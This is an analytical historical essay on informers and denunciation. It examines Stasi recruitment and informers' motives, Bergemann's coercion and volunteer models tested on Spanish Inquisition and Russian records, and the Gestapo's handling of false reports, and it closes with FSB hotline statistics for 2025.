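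Officers also recruited the people who were easiest to get. The 1968 guideline allowed them to enlist members of the ruling party only in justified exceptional cases, because party members were of limited use for finding out what its critics were doing. In 1975 Mielke asked why his officers were ignoring this order, yet party members still made up more than half of all informers. Henke and Engelmann write in their introduction that recruitment was often hardest where the Stasi most needed informers.

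In March 1986, inspectors visited the district office in Nauen, west of Berlin, which had an above-average reputation and ranked second in its region for recruiting IMBs, the most valuable informers. They found many informers whom no officer was meeting, too many collaborators who only provided flats or similar help, and recruitments that broke the guideline.

Müller-Enbergs said in his talk that only 5 per cent of reports had consequences for the person concerned. He added that any report could do harm, and no informer could know whether his own had. Even 5 per cent could affect many people. Officers in Perleberg, a district of about 90,000 people, held 2,168 meetings with informers in 1988. If each meeting produced one report, about 108 reports that year would have had consequences, or roughly two a week.

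### Can historians trust the reports?

A remark recorded in a Stasi file has usually passed through at least two people's memories. The informer recalled what someone had said, and the handler often did not write down the informer's account until later. Mielke warned in October 1988 that such reports were turning into records from memory, coloured by the handler's own judgements. A quotation may therefore give the gist of what a person said, but historians cannot assume that it is word for word.

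Some officers invented informers or registered people without their knowledge. Müller-Enbergs considers this extremely rare and finds it mainly in the 1950s. The Stasi's own checks exposed such files, which can be recognised by their few thin reports, spaced far apart and supposedly given orally. The files seldom cover as much as a year. Most of the officers responsible were very young. Tighter controls later made such fraud increasingly difficult.

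Henke and Engelmann argue that the files are generally valuable because the Stasi needed accurate information. They trust its judgements less, because its officers saw the world through party doctrine. A list of the people at a meeting is therefore better evidence than an officer's opinion of their motives. Henke and Engelmann are most cautious about interrogation records from the 1950s, some of which contain absurd confessions that officers can only have obtained by terror. There is also an outside check on Lehmann's report, because in 1995 "Stephana" told Müller-Enbergs how she remembered her recruitment, and her account largely matched the report.

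Registration as an informer can be misleading too. Catholic bishops appointed priests to speak to the Stasi on the Church's behalf, and officers registered these priests as IMs. Bernd Schäfer, who worked on an inquiry for the bishops, argues that the Stasi gave out the label freely and that these conversations, which the bishops knew about, were only partly secret. Henke and Engelmann reply that he underestimates how professional the officers were. They think comparing the Stasi's files with the Church's could show whether some of the priests went further than their bishops knew. The same test could help wherever another institution kept records of its contacts with the Stasi.

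### Why people agreed

The Stasi surveyed its own informers about their motives. In about 1967 one of its officers, Manfred Hempel, had a representative selection of informers in the Potsdam region fill in a questionnaire for his dissertation. All were East German citizens. Their answers fell into eight groups:

| Motive for agreeing | Share of informers |
|---|---|
| Recognised that society needed the work | 60.5% |
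| Moral duty or conscience | 49.1% |
| Practical aims in life | 36.9% |
| Personal advantage | 27.4% |
| Pressure or coercion | 23.4% |
| Attraction of the activity itself | 11.9% |
| Wish to succeed or avoid failure | 11.4% |
| Social identification | 11.2% |

The shares add up to about 232 per cent, so the average informer gave more than two motives. Conviction was by far the most common, but the informers were answering questions from a secret police force that could still reward or punish them. Hempel therefore advised readers to treat flattering results as maximum values and unflattering ones as minimum values.

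His checks could not remove this bias. He questioned a tenth of the informers again five months later and got much the same answers, but informers who gave a convenient answer the first time could have repeated it. He also asked the handlers to rate how truthful their informers were. Their ratings averaged 6.1 out of 7, but they had an interest in vouching for people they had recruited.

If Hempel's advice is sound, the figure for pressure is the most informative in the table. At least 23 per cent of informers felt that pressure or coercion had played a part and told the Stasi so. Decades later, Müller-Enbergs said in a talk that one in two had agreed out of cowardice or fear of reprisals. His figure may be closer to the truth, but the account of his talk does not explain how he arrived at it.

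According to the archive's notes, blackmail was rare, although officers used it and similar methods comparatively often in the 1950s and 1960s. Many candidates may still have been afraid, because an officer did not have to threaten someone who already expected trouble if he refused. "Fuchs" later wrote to the justice ministry that, as a prison employee, he had expected repercussions if he did not cooperate. He was contesting his dismissal for having been an informer, so he had a reason to stress his fear.

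Another internal study, from Karl-Marx-Stadt in 1968, concluded that the Stasi had recruited 81 per cent of informers through their political convictions. Miller distrusts this figure because conviction was officially the preferred basis for recruitment, which gave both handlers and researchers a reason to report it. When she interviewed former informers after 1990, "Katrin" and "Wolfgang" stressed their loyalty to East Germany, but she thinks they may have exaggerated it to justify themselves to a public that had turned against informers.

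### Who refused?

About one in three people the Stasi tried to recruit refused, according to Müller-Enbergs. If that rate held throughout the Stasi's history, his estimate of 620,000 collaborators would imply roughly 310,000 refusals, though this is a crude calculation.

The refusal rate is also a poor measure of how willing East Germans in general were to inform, because officers approached people only after a secret background check had suggested that they might agree. A random selection of citizens would probably have refused more often. Nor does the rate include people who agreed and then did nothing, which was another way of refusing.

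Müller-Enbergs described one such case, of an eleven-year-old boy who broke into his school to steal the class register so that his parents wouldn't see his bad marks. The caretaker who caught him was the school's only informer, and he called his handler instead of the police. The officer asked the boy for a report on his teacher. The boy agreed but wrote nothing, then promised to come to a meeting but stayed away. The head teacher summoned him and sent him in to the officer, who asked why he was not keeping his commitments. The boy answered that he had learned at home not to tell tales. After that the Stasi left him alone, and he finished school and studied medicine.

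The officers could have used the break-in against him but evidently decided not to. Müller-Enbergs also described an old woman in the 1950s who told a Stasi man that she would not work with the "red Gestapo". Nothing happened to her either. He concluded that people could say no, but much depended on the individual officer.

Two cases cannot show how often refusal had consequences. Someone who refused and later failed to get a promotion might never have found out whether the refusal was the reason. A candidate also could not know in advance whether an officer would carry out a threat. Former informers who say they had no choice may therefore be honestly describing how things looked to them, even if they could have refused safely.

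There is less evidence about why people refused. The boy cited a family rule against telling tales, and the old woman objected on political grounds. Hempel also studied East Germans who had refused or broken off contact between 1961 and 1966. He found so little useful material in the Stasi's documents that he had some of these people interviewed. Because they were explaining themselves to the Stasi, they had good reason to offer a harmless excuse.

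### Telling other people

Because informers had to stay undetected, officers often had a candidate sign a promise to keep their conversation secret before asking for a full pledge. "Rolf" signed such a promise in August 1986. The promise was also a small first commitment that made the next one easier.

Because informers had to work in secret, a candidate could avoid recruitment by telling his friends or colleagues that the Stasi had approached him. He was then no longer much use for reporting on them. The Stasi called this *Dekonspiration* (loss of secrecy), and its guidelines treated it as a ground for ending contact. A candidate could refuse this way without arguing with the officer or admitting to any political objection.

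Disclosure worked best if the candidate told the people the Stasi wanted him to watch. Telling his wife might not have affected a plan to use him at work. Disclosure did not always keep a person out of the register either, since the Stasi listed the Catholic priests as informers even though their bishops knew about their talks with the Stasi. It took some courage, because the candidate had to break a promise to the secret police and trust that his friends would believe he had refused.

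### Reports from people nobody had recruited

East Germans also reported one another without being recruited, but historians have studied this much less. Gieseke (2010), in *Denunziations- und Informantenberichte als Quellen der Alltagsgeschichte*, complains that research follows the Stasi's own categories and concentrates almost entirely on recruited informers, largely ignoring spontaneous denunciations and officials' contacts with the police. *Politische Denunziation in der DDR* (2014) makes the same criticism and examines how denouncers communicated with the authorities.

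*Hinter vorgehaltener Hand* (Krätzner, 2015) collects work on this wider field, including Hedwig Richter's chapter on routine reporting in government offices, political parties and firms, and Christian Halbrock's on how the dictatorship collected information through its many small local channels. Krätzner considers whether the term "denunciation" can be applied to East Germany. The term is hard to apply because many people there had to write reports as part of their jobs. A manager who described a worker's political attitude in a routine assessment was doing his job. If he added something he had heard at a party, he was closer to a denouncer, though both remarks might be in the same document.

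The Stasi's own categories do not make this distinction clearly either. Müller-Enbergs called the GMS classic denouncers who betrayed friends and neighbours of their own accord, but the archive's check in Nordhausen supports this description for only 30 per cent of the GMS there.

Many reports never had to reach the Stasi, because East Germans could complain about a colleague to the party organisation, the employer or the ordinary police, any of which could deal with the matter without opening a Stasi file. The Stasi also received a great deal of information from the unregistered contact persons whom Bruce describes. The size of the informer network is therefore no evidence that East Germans rarely volunteered information. Historians have counted recruited informers far more carefully than denouncers, mainly because the Stasi kept a register of its recruits.

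## Why did people denounce others?

The Stasi could ask its recruits why they had agreed to help, but most denouncers left only the denunciation itself. Few would have admitted to a dictatorship's police that they wanted revenge on a neighbour. Bergemann points out that denouncers had reason to state their true motives only if these matched the official ideology. Researchers therefore try to infer motives from the person accused, the accusation and what the denouncer could expect to gain.

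### What each explanation predicts

The main candidates are belief, hostility between groups, fear, reward and private conflict.

Sheila Fitzpatrick and Robert Gellately report few cases of real ideological fervour among denouncers in their introduction to *Accusatory Practices* (1997), a collection on modern Europe. In a passage that Bergemann quotes, they say that only a minority even used the language of devotion to the nation or the party. Denouncers who acted from belief should have used the regime's language and reported real offences, whoever committed them. The rarity of such language counts against belief as a motive, because even someone with a private grudge could easily have used it. But belief probably played some part in Nazi Germany, where party members made a disproportionate share of the reports, although they may also have found it easier to walk into a party office and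 expect a hearing.

Bergemann rejects hostility between ethnic or religious groups as a general explanation for denunciation, because people also denounce each other where there is no such conflict, and because many non-Jewish Germans denounced one another under Nazism. If such hostility were the main cause, most accusations would cross group lines. Hostility could still have motivated some denunciations, such as reports on Jews in hiding.

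People who are frightened or hope for a reward will try to tell the authorities what they want to hear. Fitzpatrick found that many Soviet communists wrote denunciations during Stalin's Great Purge as a precaution. *More than Victims?*, Borhi's paper on Hungary, summarises her findings and also describes a denunciation made for reward. In 1952 a Mrs Csizmazia told the Hungarian security service that people in her village had murdered Soviet officers. In fact, a Soviet soldier had died when his own handgun went off during a struggle with a man trying to stop him from raping a woman. The authorities executed seven people. The authorities had offered shoes, clothing, food and a decoration for such reports, and Mrs Csizmazia was so pleased with her reward that she said she would keep reporting.

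If private conflict drives denunciation, people will mostly accuse someone they know and have fallen out with, and they will do so under any government that accepts denunciations.

### The coercion model and the volunteer model

Bergemann turns these explanations into two models, which differ in the incentives the authorities create. In the coercion model, the authorities threaten people who do not denounce or reward those who do, so a potential denouncer thinks mainly about how to satisfy them. In the volunteer model, the authorities welcome reports but neither punish silence nor pay for information. The only benefit to a denouncer is the harm done to somebody else, so he thinks about his rivals. Bergemann calls these rivalries "negative ties", meaning lasting dislikes that often grow out of competition for money, status or power.

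Both models assume self-interest, but they predict different targets. Volunteers would accuse people of similar status who live nearby and whom they know well, since ruining a distant stranger or a great lord does little for the accuser's own standing. They would usually name one person, because most people have few real enemies. Someone under pressure would name more people, to seem helpful, and choose those who fit the authorities' idea of a typical offender. Bergemann expects false reports under both models.

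He describes the models as ideal types, which real cases may combine. To compare them, he needed a setting where some people were under pressure to denounce and others were not, but the two groups were otherwise as similar as possible. He found one such setting in fifteenth-century Spain and another in seventeenth-century Russia.

### The Soria files

Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon appointed the first judges of the Spanish Inquisition in 1480. The judges looked for *conversos* (Christians of Jewish origin) who still practised Judaism in secret. They travelled from village to village, and in each one an inquisitor preached a sermon on what counted as a crime and told people to confess and denounce others.

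In the first two decades of the Spanish Inquisition, the inquisitor followed his sermon with an Edict of Grace. This gave people a period, usually 30 days, to escape trial and the stake by telling him everything they knew, including about others. A converso who kept quiet took a serious risk, since the tribunal in Valencia convicted 99.4 per cent of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530.

In 1500 the Edict of Faith replaced the Edict of Grace. Inquisitors still urged people to come forward but no longer promised to protect them if they did. According to Bergemann, nothing else about the institution changed. The promise had become worthless by then, because the Valencia tribunal had gone on to try 88 per cent of those who had cooperated under it, and people throughout the kingdom knew this. For a converso, the change turned a coercive system into a voluntary one.

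Notaries in the diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma, in north-central Spain, recorded 554 complaints between 1486 and 1502. Bergemann excluded 86 from Jews, who had not been under the same pressure as conversos, and compared the other 468.

| | Before 1500 (171 complaints) | From 1500 (297 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Target lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Median distance, if in another village | 96 km | 30 km |
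| Close relationship with the target | 27% | 51% |
| Target of the same sex | 68% | 80% |
| Denouncer named several people | 23% | 13% |
| Accusation of Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
| Target already dead | 25% | 5% |

All these differences are in the direction that the models predict, and they are too large to be due to chance. (For the distances, Bergemann tested the mean, which fell from 108 to 73 kilometres.) Denouncing a dead person gave no advantage over a rival, but the inquisitors did put the dead on trial, so a frightened converso could show a willingness to cooperate by naming one. Six people admitted to past enmity with the person they accused, and all six came forward after 1500.

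### Weaknesses of the comparison

The comparison has no control group, and the edict was not the only thing that had changed by 1500. Only five of the complaints date from 1493 to 1499, so nearly all the early ones are from 1492 or before. In 1492 the crown expelled all Jews who refused to convert. Conversos in the later period therefore no longer had practising Jews as neighbours, which alone might explain why fewer people accused them of Jewish practices.

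Some of the other differences could have arisen because the Inquisition was new. New inquisitors would hear decades of old stories, many of them second-hand and about people who had since died. The share of targets who were dead may therefore have fallen from 25 to 5 per cent because this backlog shrank. Bergemann does not report whether the other differences remain when dead targets are excluded.

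It is also uncertain who the denouncers were. Their names show which of them were Jews, but not which were conversos and which were "Old Christians", who had no Jewish ancestry and whom the Edict of Grace put under no pressure. Other historians found that most denouncers in Ciudad Real and Valencia were conversos. Bergemann adds that if most of the Soria denouncers had been Old Christians, the pattern should not have changed in 1500. This second argument is circular, because it assumes that the edict caused the change, which is what he set out to test.

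The Soria files are good evidence that people under pressure reported a wider range of people. Even if the edict did cause this change, the files are weaker evidence that those who came forward without pressure meant to harm a rival. A pious villager with no enemies would also have reported mostly people from his own village, because he knew what they did.

### Prisoners and free people in Russia

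Mikhail Romanov became tsar of Russia in 1613, after years of famine and civil war. Russian nobles had long had a duty to report treasonable words and acts, and he extended this duty, known as the Sovereign's Word and Deed, to all classes. People did not treat it as much of a duty. Nobody rewarded them for reporting or punished them for staying silent, and officials could jail a denouncer during the investigation or torture him if they thought he was withholding information. People still denounced others, which suggests they had strong reasons.

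Prisoners had an additional reason, because they widely believed that useful information could get them out of jail. Someone being arrested or beaten could also call out that he knew of a Sovereign's Word or Deed, and officials then had to stop and open an inquiry. Bergemann started with 453 denunciations from 1600 to 1649. He removed those by nobles and three from before 1613, then compared 177 by prisoners and people under arrest or being beaten with 234 by free people.

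The prisoners named several people in 18 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for free denouncers. They named no one in almost a third of their denunciations, while only 7 per cent of free denouncers left out the name. Among the prisoners, 46 per cent demanded to give their evidence to the tsar in person, compared with 6 per cent of free denouncers. Investigators judged 74 per cent of the prisoners' denunciations to be false, compared with 28 per cent of those by free people.

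The evidence for other predictions was weaker. Free people were slightly more likely than prisoners to accuse someone from their own region (88 per cent against 81) and someone of their own social status (45 per cent against 35), but the first difference is only borderline significant and the second could easily be chance. The files contain too little about how well people knew each other to test whether volunteers chose closer targets. Bergemann acknowledges that prisoners may also have differed from free people in other ways, such as how readily they lied.

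Some denouncers confessed that they had lied and explained why. Among these, 18 per cent of the free people admitted to spite, compared with 2 per cent of the prisoners. Bergemann emphasises the difference, but 18 per cent is low if spite is supposed to be the main motive of volunteers, and just as many free people said they had hoped for some benefit from the authorities. Many others pleaded drunkenness or insanity. These may have been safer excuses than spite, so the true share who acted out of spite could be higher.

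Bergemann also uses the false reports to dispute the historian Angela Rustemeyer's view that Russians denounced out of loyalty to a tsar whose honour they held sacred. The false reports do make it hard to believe that loyalty explains every denunciation. But investigators did not find most of the free people's denunciations false, and a loyal subject who had misheard a drunken remark could have made a false one in good faith.

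Together, the two cases are solid evidence that threats and rewards change whom people denounce, but they show less clearly why people denounce when the authorities offer nothing.

### The state in private quarrels

Bergemann concludes that a voluntary system is cheaper for the state, and also safer because people blame their neighbours for the denunciations rather than the government. He contrasts the small Gestapo with the secret police of the Soviet Union, which he regards as a coercive system. The Soviet force had one officer for every 500 residents, though he acknowledges that it was larger for other reasons too.

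But Soviet citizens also wrote voluntarily, sending large numbers of letters to party leaders, government agencies and newspapers. Denunciations were one kind among many complaints and appeals. Fitzpatrick, quoted by Bergemann, studied such letters from the 1930s and noticed that many writers had "personal agendas". According to Borhi's summary, she also saw complaints about abuse of power as a weapon of the weak. The favourite targets were collective farm chairmen, and one writer complained that "these kulak scum" kept the grain while honest workers went hungry.

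Letters of this kind do not fit the prediction that volunteers denounce people of similar status. A farm chairman stood well above the peasants who denounced him, and they had few other ways to act against him. It is also hard to tell whether they acted from private interest. A peasant who accused the chairman of stealing grain may have wanted his job, but the peasant may also have been hungry, and the accusation may have been true.

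Other denouncers used the police to win a quarrel. Bergemann notes Jan Gross's finding that people in Poland during the Second World War often denounced others to settle personal scores. Borhi explains that when a dictatorship invited denunciations and acted on them, it let its subjects use its power to punish.

His own example is a feud between two sisters, Mrs M and Mrs L, in a Hungarian provincial town. When the Germans invaded in March 1944, the two were quarrelling over their father's estate. Mrs M got German soldiers to loot Mrs L's house and take what Mrs M thought was hers. Mrs L then denounced Mrs M's half-Jewish daughter to the Gestapo and accused the family of hiding Jews, which was true, and of running a secret radio station. The Gestapo arrested mother and daughter but released them after a German officer whom Mrs M knew intervened. Under communist rule, Mrs L denounced her sister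 again to the new political police, hoping to have her interned. Mrs M had Mrs L tried for war crimes in 1950. The judge acquitted Mrs L and told both sides they were adept at "exploiting the levers of power".

The sisters carried on their quarrel under two governments with opposed ideologies, using much the same methods. One feud can't show how common such cases were, but it does show that a denouncer needed little belief in the government she wrote to, and that a true accusation can be as malicious as a false one.

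### Wives who denounced their husbands

In *Women's Modes of Behaviour in National Socialist Alltag (1933-1945)*, Joshi (2002) identifies marriage as the main source of the private conflicts behind denunciations. In the Gestapo's Düsseldorf files, she found wives denouncing husbands in almost every type of case she sampled, but hardly ever a husband denouncing his wife. Some wives had been beaten or abandoned, while others had found another man or wanted to punish a former husband.

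In June 1939 the police received a report from a working-class woman to whom Joshi gives the pseudonym Frau Hof. Most of it was about her husband's violence. She wrote that he had broken her leg in 1933, hidden a venereal disease from her, and beaten her "half dead" a few days earlier. She then came to what she called "the main point", that he was left-wing and had called Hitler and Göring criminals. She had already filed for divorce and reported him to the health authorities. The Gestapo concluded that she wanted to get rid of him. It let him off with a warning about his language and a fine of ten marks for owning an unlicensed pistol.

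Another wife, Frau Kremer, had taken refuge from her husband with a neighbour, the air raid warden in her building. The neighbour confirmed both the beatings and the political remarks. Herr Kremer, who had already served six months for similar remarks, was sentenced to a year and four months in prison.

Joshi calls this behaviour "inverted emancipation". In her view, the wives wanted to escape oppressive husbands and presented them as enemies of the state because the authorities were more likely to act on that accusation. She infers the motive largely from the order and length of the complaints. This is a matter of judgement, though Frau Hof's report is hard to read any other way.

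These wives only partly fit the volunteer model. They acted on a private conflict, and nobody forced them to report. But Bergemann did not expect people to denounce their closest relatives, and few did in his material (nine cases in Soria and six in Russia). A battered wife had also suffered a real injury and wanted an authority to stop it, much like someone who calls the police about an assault. She was not competing with an equal for status. "Settling scores" describes her motive poorly, although it fits the wives who wanted to get rid of a husband to be with a new partner.

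### Were most denouncers women?

Dörner collected the available counts, and they all contradict the old belief that denunciation was typical of women. Joshi's material could easily strengthen that belief. The German writer Jörg Friedrich called denunciation "a female domain" in 1984, and in 1990 Helga Schubert published *Judasfrauen* ("Judas women"), about ten women who had denounced people under the Nazis.

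Among denouncers whose sex is known, women made up 12 per cent in Lippe and 25 per cent in the Cologne area. The figures for Treachery Act cases in Krefeld, Lower Franconia and the Palatinate are within this range. Women were about 17 per cent of the people whose reports led to proceedings before the People's Court. Courts that tried denouncers after 1945 also dealt mainly with men. Women made up 19 per cent of the accused in Lippe and 30 per cent in a large published collection of judgments on Nazi crimes.

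Men spent more time in pubs and workplaces, where they could overhear more, but Dörner does not think this explains the whole gap. Women reported far fewer remarks than men even when the remarks were made in homes, where women were present at least as often. He suggests that many women left it to the head of the household to go to the authorities, especially about politics. If so, the person named in the file was not always the one who had wanted to report.

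Joshi's finding is compatible with these counts, because wives can make nearly all the denunciations between spouses while women make only a small minority overall, as long as most cases have nothing to do with marriage. Dörner doubts Mallmann and Paul's claim that women dominated denunciation within the family, but his evidence covers speech offences in general, while Joshi studied couples. Dörner also warns that the shares may differ for race defilement and for contact with foreign workers, because who denounces depends on which part of life the state has criminalized.

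### Why most witnesses stayed silent

About half of violent crimes in the United States go unreported, according to official estimates cited in Knowable Magazine's interview with Bergemann. So it is not surprising that most Germans who heard a forbidden remark did not report it, and their silence did not necessarily mean they opposed the regime.

Dörner found several reasons in the case files why witnesses were reluctant to report a remark. Some liked the speaker or agreed with him. Others feared that he or his relatives would take revenge, for instance by accusing them in return or damaging their business. As defeat came closer, they also had to consider that the Allies or a new German government might punish them. The files give only a partial view, since they contain only remarks that somebody eventually reported.

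Many witnesses also feared for their standing among neighbours and colleagues, who often disapproved of anyone who reported a "decent" person for political reasons. A 2010 survey of American federal employees suggests how such loyalties affect reporting. Nearly 3,000 of about 40,000 respondents knew of wrongdoing by a colleague. Bergemann and a co-author found that members of close-knit teams were less likely to report one another but more likely to report somebody from outside the team, probably because they could count on their teammates' support. Federal offices are very different from Nazi Germany, but the same mechanism would help explain why party members, whose friends would approve, were over-represented among denouncers there, and why communists and committed Catholics were over-represented among the accused.

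A whole community could sometimes protect itself this way. The historian Henry Kamen, whom Bergemann cites, writes that fear of the Inquisition was almost absent in many Spanish communities with little internal conflict. He says "the tribunal was impotent" where people refused to cooperate.

Some German witnesses kept quiet because they could not control what would happen after a report. Dörner describes the consequences as an avalanche that could bury the accused person's family along with him. A man who thought a loud-mouthed workmate deserved a fright could not know whether the Gestapo would let the workmate go with a warning or send him to a concentration camp, and by then it would be too late to withdraw the report.

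## How did political police deal with false and malicious reports?

When a report arrived, the police had to decide whether to believe it and whether it mattered. A denouncer might be lying, or might have misheard a remark through a wall and reported it in good faith. Other reports were accurate but were made out of spite. Borhi mentions a man in Nazi Germany who denounced his son-in-law for listening to foreign broadcasts, though the real cause was a domestic conflict. The accusation may still have been true. Some accurate reports were too trivial to be worth an officer's time.

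The police could try to deter lies by punishing liars, but punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes, because people who make them believe what they are saying. Spite is a reason to check a witness's story, but the story may still be true.

A report could also be partly true. Mrs Csizmazia, a Hungarian villager, reported a soldier's accidental death as the murder of several officers. The security service investigated her report and the case still ended in seven executions, so a conviction does not prove that the denouncer was right.

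### Why most reports of rare offences are wrong

Suppose that *b* is the share of the population who are real opponents, *h* is the chance that somebody reports an opponent, and *f* is the chance that somebody wrongly reports anyone else as one. Then the share of reported people who really are opponents is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 100 belong to an underground group. Residents report 20 per cent of the members and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. The police receive 20 correct names and about 500 wrong ones, so fewer than 4 per cent of the people on their list are members. Residents are forty times as likely to report a member as a non-member, but most of the names are still wrong because the town has 999 non-members for every member.

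The result is very different for a common offence such as grumbling about the government.

| | Underground membership | Grumbling |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders in the town | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of offenders reported | 20% | 1% |
| Share of others wrongly reported | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Correct reports | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong reports | about 500 | 45 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 4% | 69% |

The Nazi regime made ordinary criticism a crime, so a denouncer who wanted to harm a neighbour often didn't need to invent anything. The neighbour had probably said something punishable at some point. Accusations of criticism were therefore more likely to be true than accusations of spying or sabotage, which deserved much more suspicion.

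Corroboration helps a great deal if the witnesses are independent. If two residents judge each person separately, with the same error rates, both will name four of the 100 members but only two or three of the 99,900 others, so about 62 per cent of the people they both name are members. Two tenants who both dislike the caretaker, or who have heard the same rumour, are not independent, and the second report adds little to the first.

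Vague official advice can lead to more false reports. According to Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026), Russia's interior ministry has told citizens that the signs of a "terrorist" include clothing unsuited to the season, large bags and an "overly focused" facial expression. If such advice led residents of the invented town to report 1 per cent of innocent people instead of 0.5 per cent, but no more of the guilty, the share of correct reports would fall from 4 to 2 per cent.

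### How the Gestapo handled doubtful reports

Like Hitler, Hermann Göring complained about denouncers. In January 1939 the interior ministry passed on his objection to people denouncing other Germans for having once bought from Jewish shops or lived in Jewish-owned houses. Göring, who by then was in charge of the economic plan for rearmament, wanted this to stop on practical grounds, since the reports concerned past dealings and disturbed the economy.

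In wartime instructions issued on 3 September 1939, Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Security Police, which included the Gestapo, ordered ruthless action against anyone who undermined the nation's will to fight. He also told officers to give a stern warning to people who made unjustified or exaggerated denunciations for personal reasons and, in malicious cases, to send them to a concentration camp.

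Germany's ordinary criminal code already punished people who knowingly made false accusations, and in May 1933 the government extended the offence to careless ones. But the offence was hard to prove. If the accuser and the accused had been alone together, an officer who could not establish that the accused had insulted Hitler usually could not establish that the accuser had made it up.

Severe punishment could also deter people with accurate information. Suppose that in the invented town it halved wrong reports, from 500 to 250, and cut correct ones by a fifth, from 20 to 16. The police would save a lot of work, but 94 per cent of the remaining reports would still be wrong, and they would miss four of the people they were looking for.

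The Gestapo relied on checking the accuser's story and credibility, which it could do because few denouncers were anonymous. Officers often discovered the private quarrel behind a report, but this did not necessarily end the case. For example, they recognized Frau Hof's personal motive but still warned her husband.

The Düsseldorf office closed about a third of protest cases, but that figure doesn't show how many reports were false. If only one witness had heard a remark, a true report of it could look exactly like an invented one. Officers also dropped accurate reports that they thought trivial, and some of the cases that went to a prosecutor must have rested on lies or mistakes. A warning was a convenient way to end a doubtful case because the Gestapo could issue one without convincing a judge.

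Ruckenbiel points out that the studies of individual denouncers all concern cases that ended in cruel punishment. Cases that officers closed after two interviews attract less attention, so histories of denunciation can easily give the impression that the police believed everything they heard.

The volume of reports alone does not support Mallmann and Paul's picture of an overstretched Gestapo in the pre-war years. The 17,168 Treachery Act reports of 1937 come to fewer than three for each of its roughly 6,500 employees. Even if only two-thirds of the staff were investigators, each had about four such reports a year. They had many other duties, and a single report could require a dozen interviews, but with this caseload they had time to look into most complaints.

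### Soviet letters after 1944

The Soviet authorities received many denunciations by post. For the collection *Accusatory Practices*, the Russian historian Vladimir Kozlov studied denunciations from 1944 to 1953 in the interior ministry's archive. He distinguishes "interested" denouncers, who wanted something for themselves, from "disinterested" ones, who presented themselves as defending the state or the public good. Officials could not rely on what writers said about their own motives. They had the allegations checked and recorded whether the facts were confirmed.

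Many of the letters accused officials of theft or abuse of power. These accusations were easier to check than reports of private remarks, since an inspector could compare the accounts with the contents of a warehouse. But the inspector might belong to the same local administration as the accused, which could give him reason to protect a colleague and search the letter-writer's past for something damaging. An entry of "not confirmed" may therefore mean either that the letter was false or that the accused had good connections.

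Kozlov's material also covers only part of what the Soviet police did. Borhi cites Sheila Fitzpatrick's finding that secret police investigations may not typically have started with voluntary denunciations. In the mass operations of 1937 and 1938, interrogators produced many of the false accusations themselves.

### What the FSB's figures for 2025 show

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic successor to the Soviet KGB, publishes some figures on the calls it receives from the public. Its statement of 10 February 2026 covered the central "telephone of trust" in Moscow and the lines of its regional offices. *Доноси до службите*, a Bulgarian news report on the statement, gives the breakdown.

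| | Calls in 2025 | Calls the FSB considered significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central line | 68,785 | 455 | 0.7% |
| Regional offices | 77,772 | 15,233 | 19.6% |
| Total | 146,557 | 15,688 | 10.7% |

The FSB described the other 89 per cent of calls as being for reference or information. Some of these callers may have asked a question, reported something the FSB already knew, or needed another agency, so it does not follow that they all lied or were mistaken. Several news outlets described all the calls as denunciations, although many may not have been.

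The regional offices rated calls as significant about thirty times as often as the central line did. Local callers may have had more specific information, or the regional offices may have used a looser standard, perhaps to impress headquarters. The FSB has not explained how it decides which calls are significant.

The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026) reports that total calls rose by 33 per cent and calls to regional offices by 88 per cent. These percentages imply about 110,000 calls in 2024, with about 41,000 going to regional offices and 69,000 to the central line. The central line received almost the same number in both years, so nearly all the increase came from the regional offices. This may be because the central line was full, as the FSB said its lines were regularly saturated, according to an AFP report in Știrile ProTV's *Câte persoane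 au sesizat anul trecut Serviciul de Spionaj al Rusiei* (2026). If so, the figures partly measure how many calls the FSB could answer and are a poor guide to whether Russians became more willing to denounce.

Another possible reason is fraud. The FSB said it had protected 6,193 people from swindlers who posed as its officers, some of them using faked FSB telephone numbers. A call to check whether an officer is genuine is not a denunciation. If each of these people accounted for one significant call, those calls would make up 39 per cent of the significant total, but the FSB did not say how it counted them.

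After checking the calls, the authorities prosecuted 18 people for terrorism, sabotage or assisting sabotage. The FSB alleged that they had set fire to transport and communications equipment on Ukrainian orders. One person was prosecuted for every 8,100 calls, or every 870 significant ones. These ratios don't measure the calls' accuracy either, because calls could concern other offences or add to existing investigations, and a prosecution in Russia is weak evidence of guilt.

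The FSB director said that Russian agencies had prevented 374 terrorism-related crimes and detained more than 2,000 people in 2025 as of 9 December (TASS, *Russian security agencies thwart over 270 terrorist attacks since early 2025*, 2025). The 18 are less than 1 per cent of the number detained. The comparison is rough, since his total covers several agencies and counts detentions, not prosecutions. Still, if the hotlines had been a main source of terrorism cases, the FSB would presumably have claimed more than 18.

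The most misleading figure is the 20 criminal cases for "knowingly false reports". These were cases against people who made hoax threats, whom callers had helped the FSB find. *Доноси до службите* specifies Article 207 of the Russian criminal code, which covers knowingly false reports of a terrorist act. Charter 97 describes the cases as false bomb threats, and Știrile ProTV says that they followed anonymous threats. TASR's *Ruská FSB hlási nárast tipov na protištátnu činnosť* (2026), a Slovak agency report, instead calls them cases of deliberately false denunciation. Russian law deals with false denunciation under Article 306, and the published figures do not include any cases under that article. They therefore don't show how many callers accused someone falsely or what happened to those who did.

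### Does noise harm the regime?

Wrong reports take up police time. If officers in the invented town spent ten hours on each of the 520 people reported as underground members, they would need about 5,200 hours, or roughly three years of work for one officer, to find 20 members. The reports would miss another 80. Too many calls can also keep an urgent one from getting through. The Slovak newspaper Pravda's *Návrat do čias sovietskych* says in its headline that the FSB's line cannot keep up and that the service recommends calling the emergency number 112.

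A regime that mainly wants to deter people may tolerate false reports, because a resident deciding whether to join the underground considers how much riskier it is to join than to stay out. Suppose the police punish everyone on the list without checking any names. They punish about 25 innocent people for each member, but a member still has a 20 per cent chance of punishment, compared with 0.5 per cent for everybody else. Joining is still forty times as dangerous as staying out, so the threat to real opponents can stay credible even when the police files are full of errors.

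This holds only while obedience offers some protection. If the police punished 20 per cent of residents regardless of what they had done, staying out of the underground would no longer make anyone safer.

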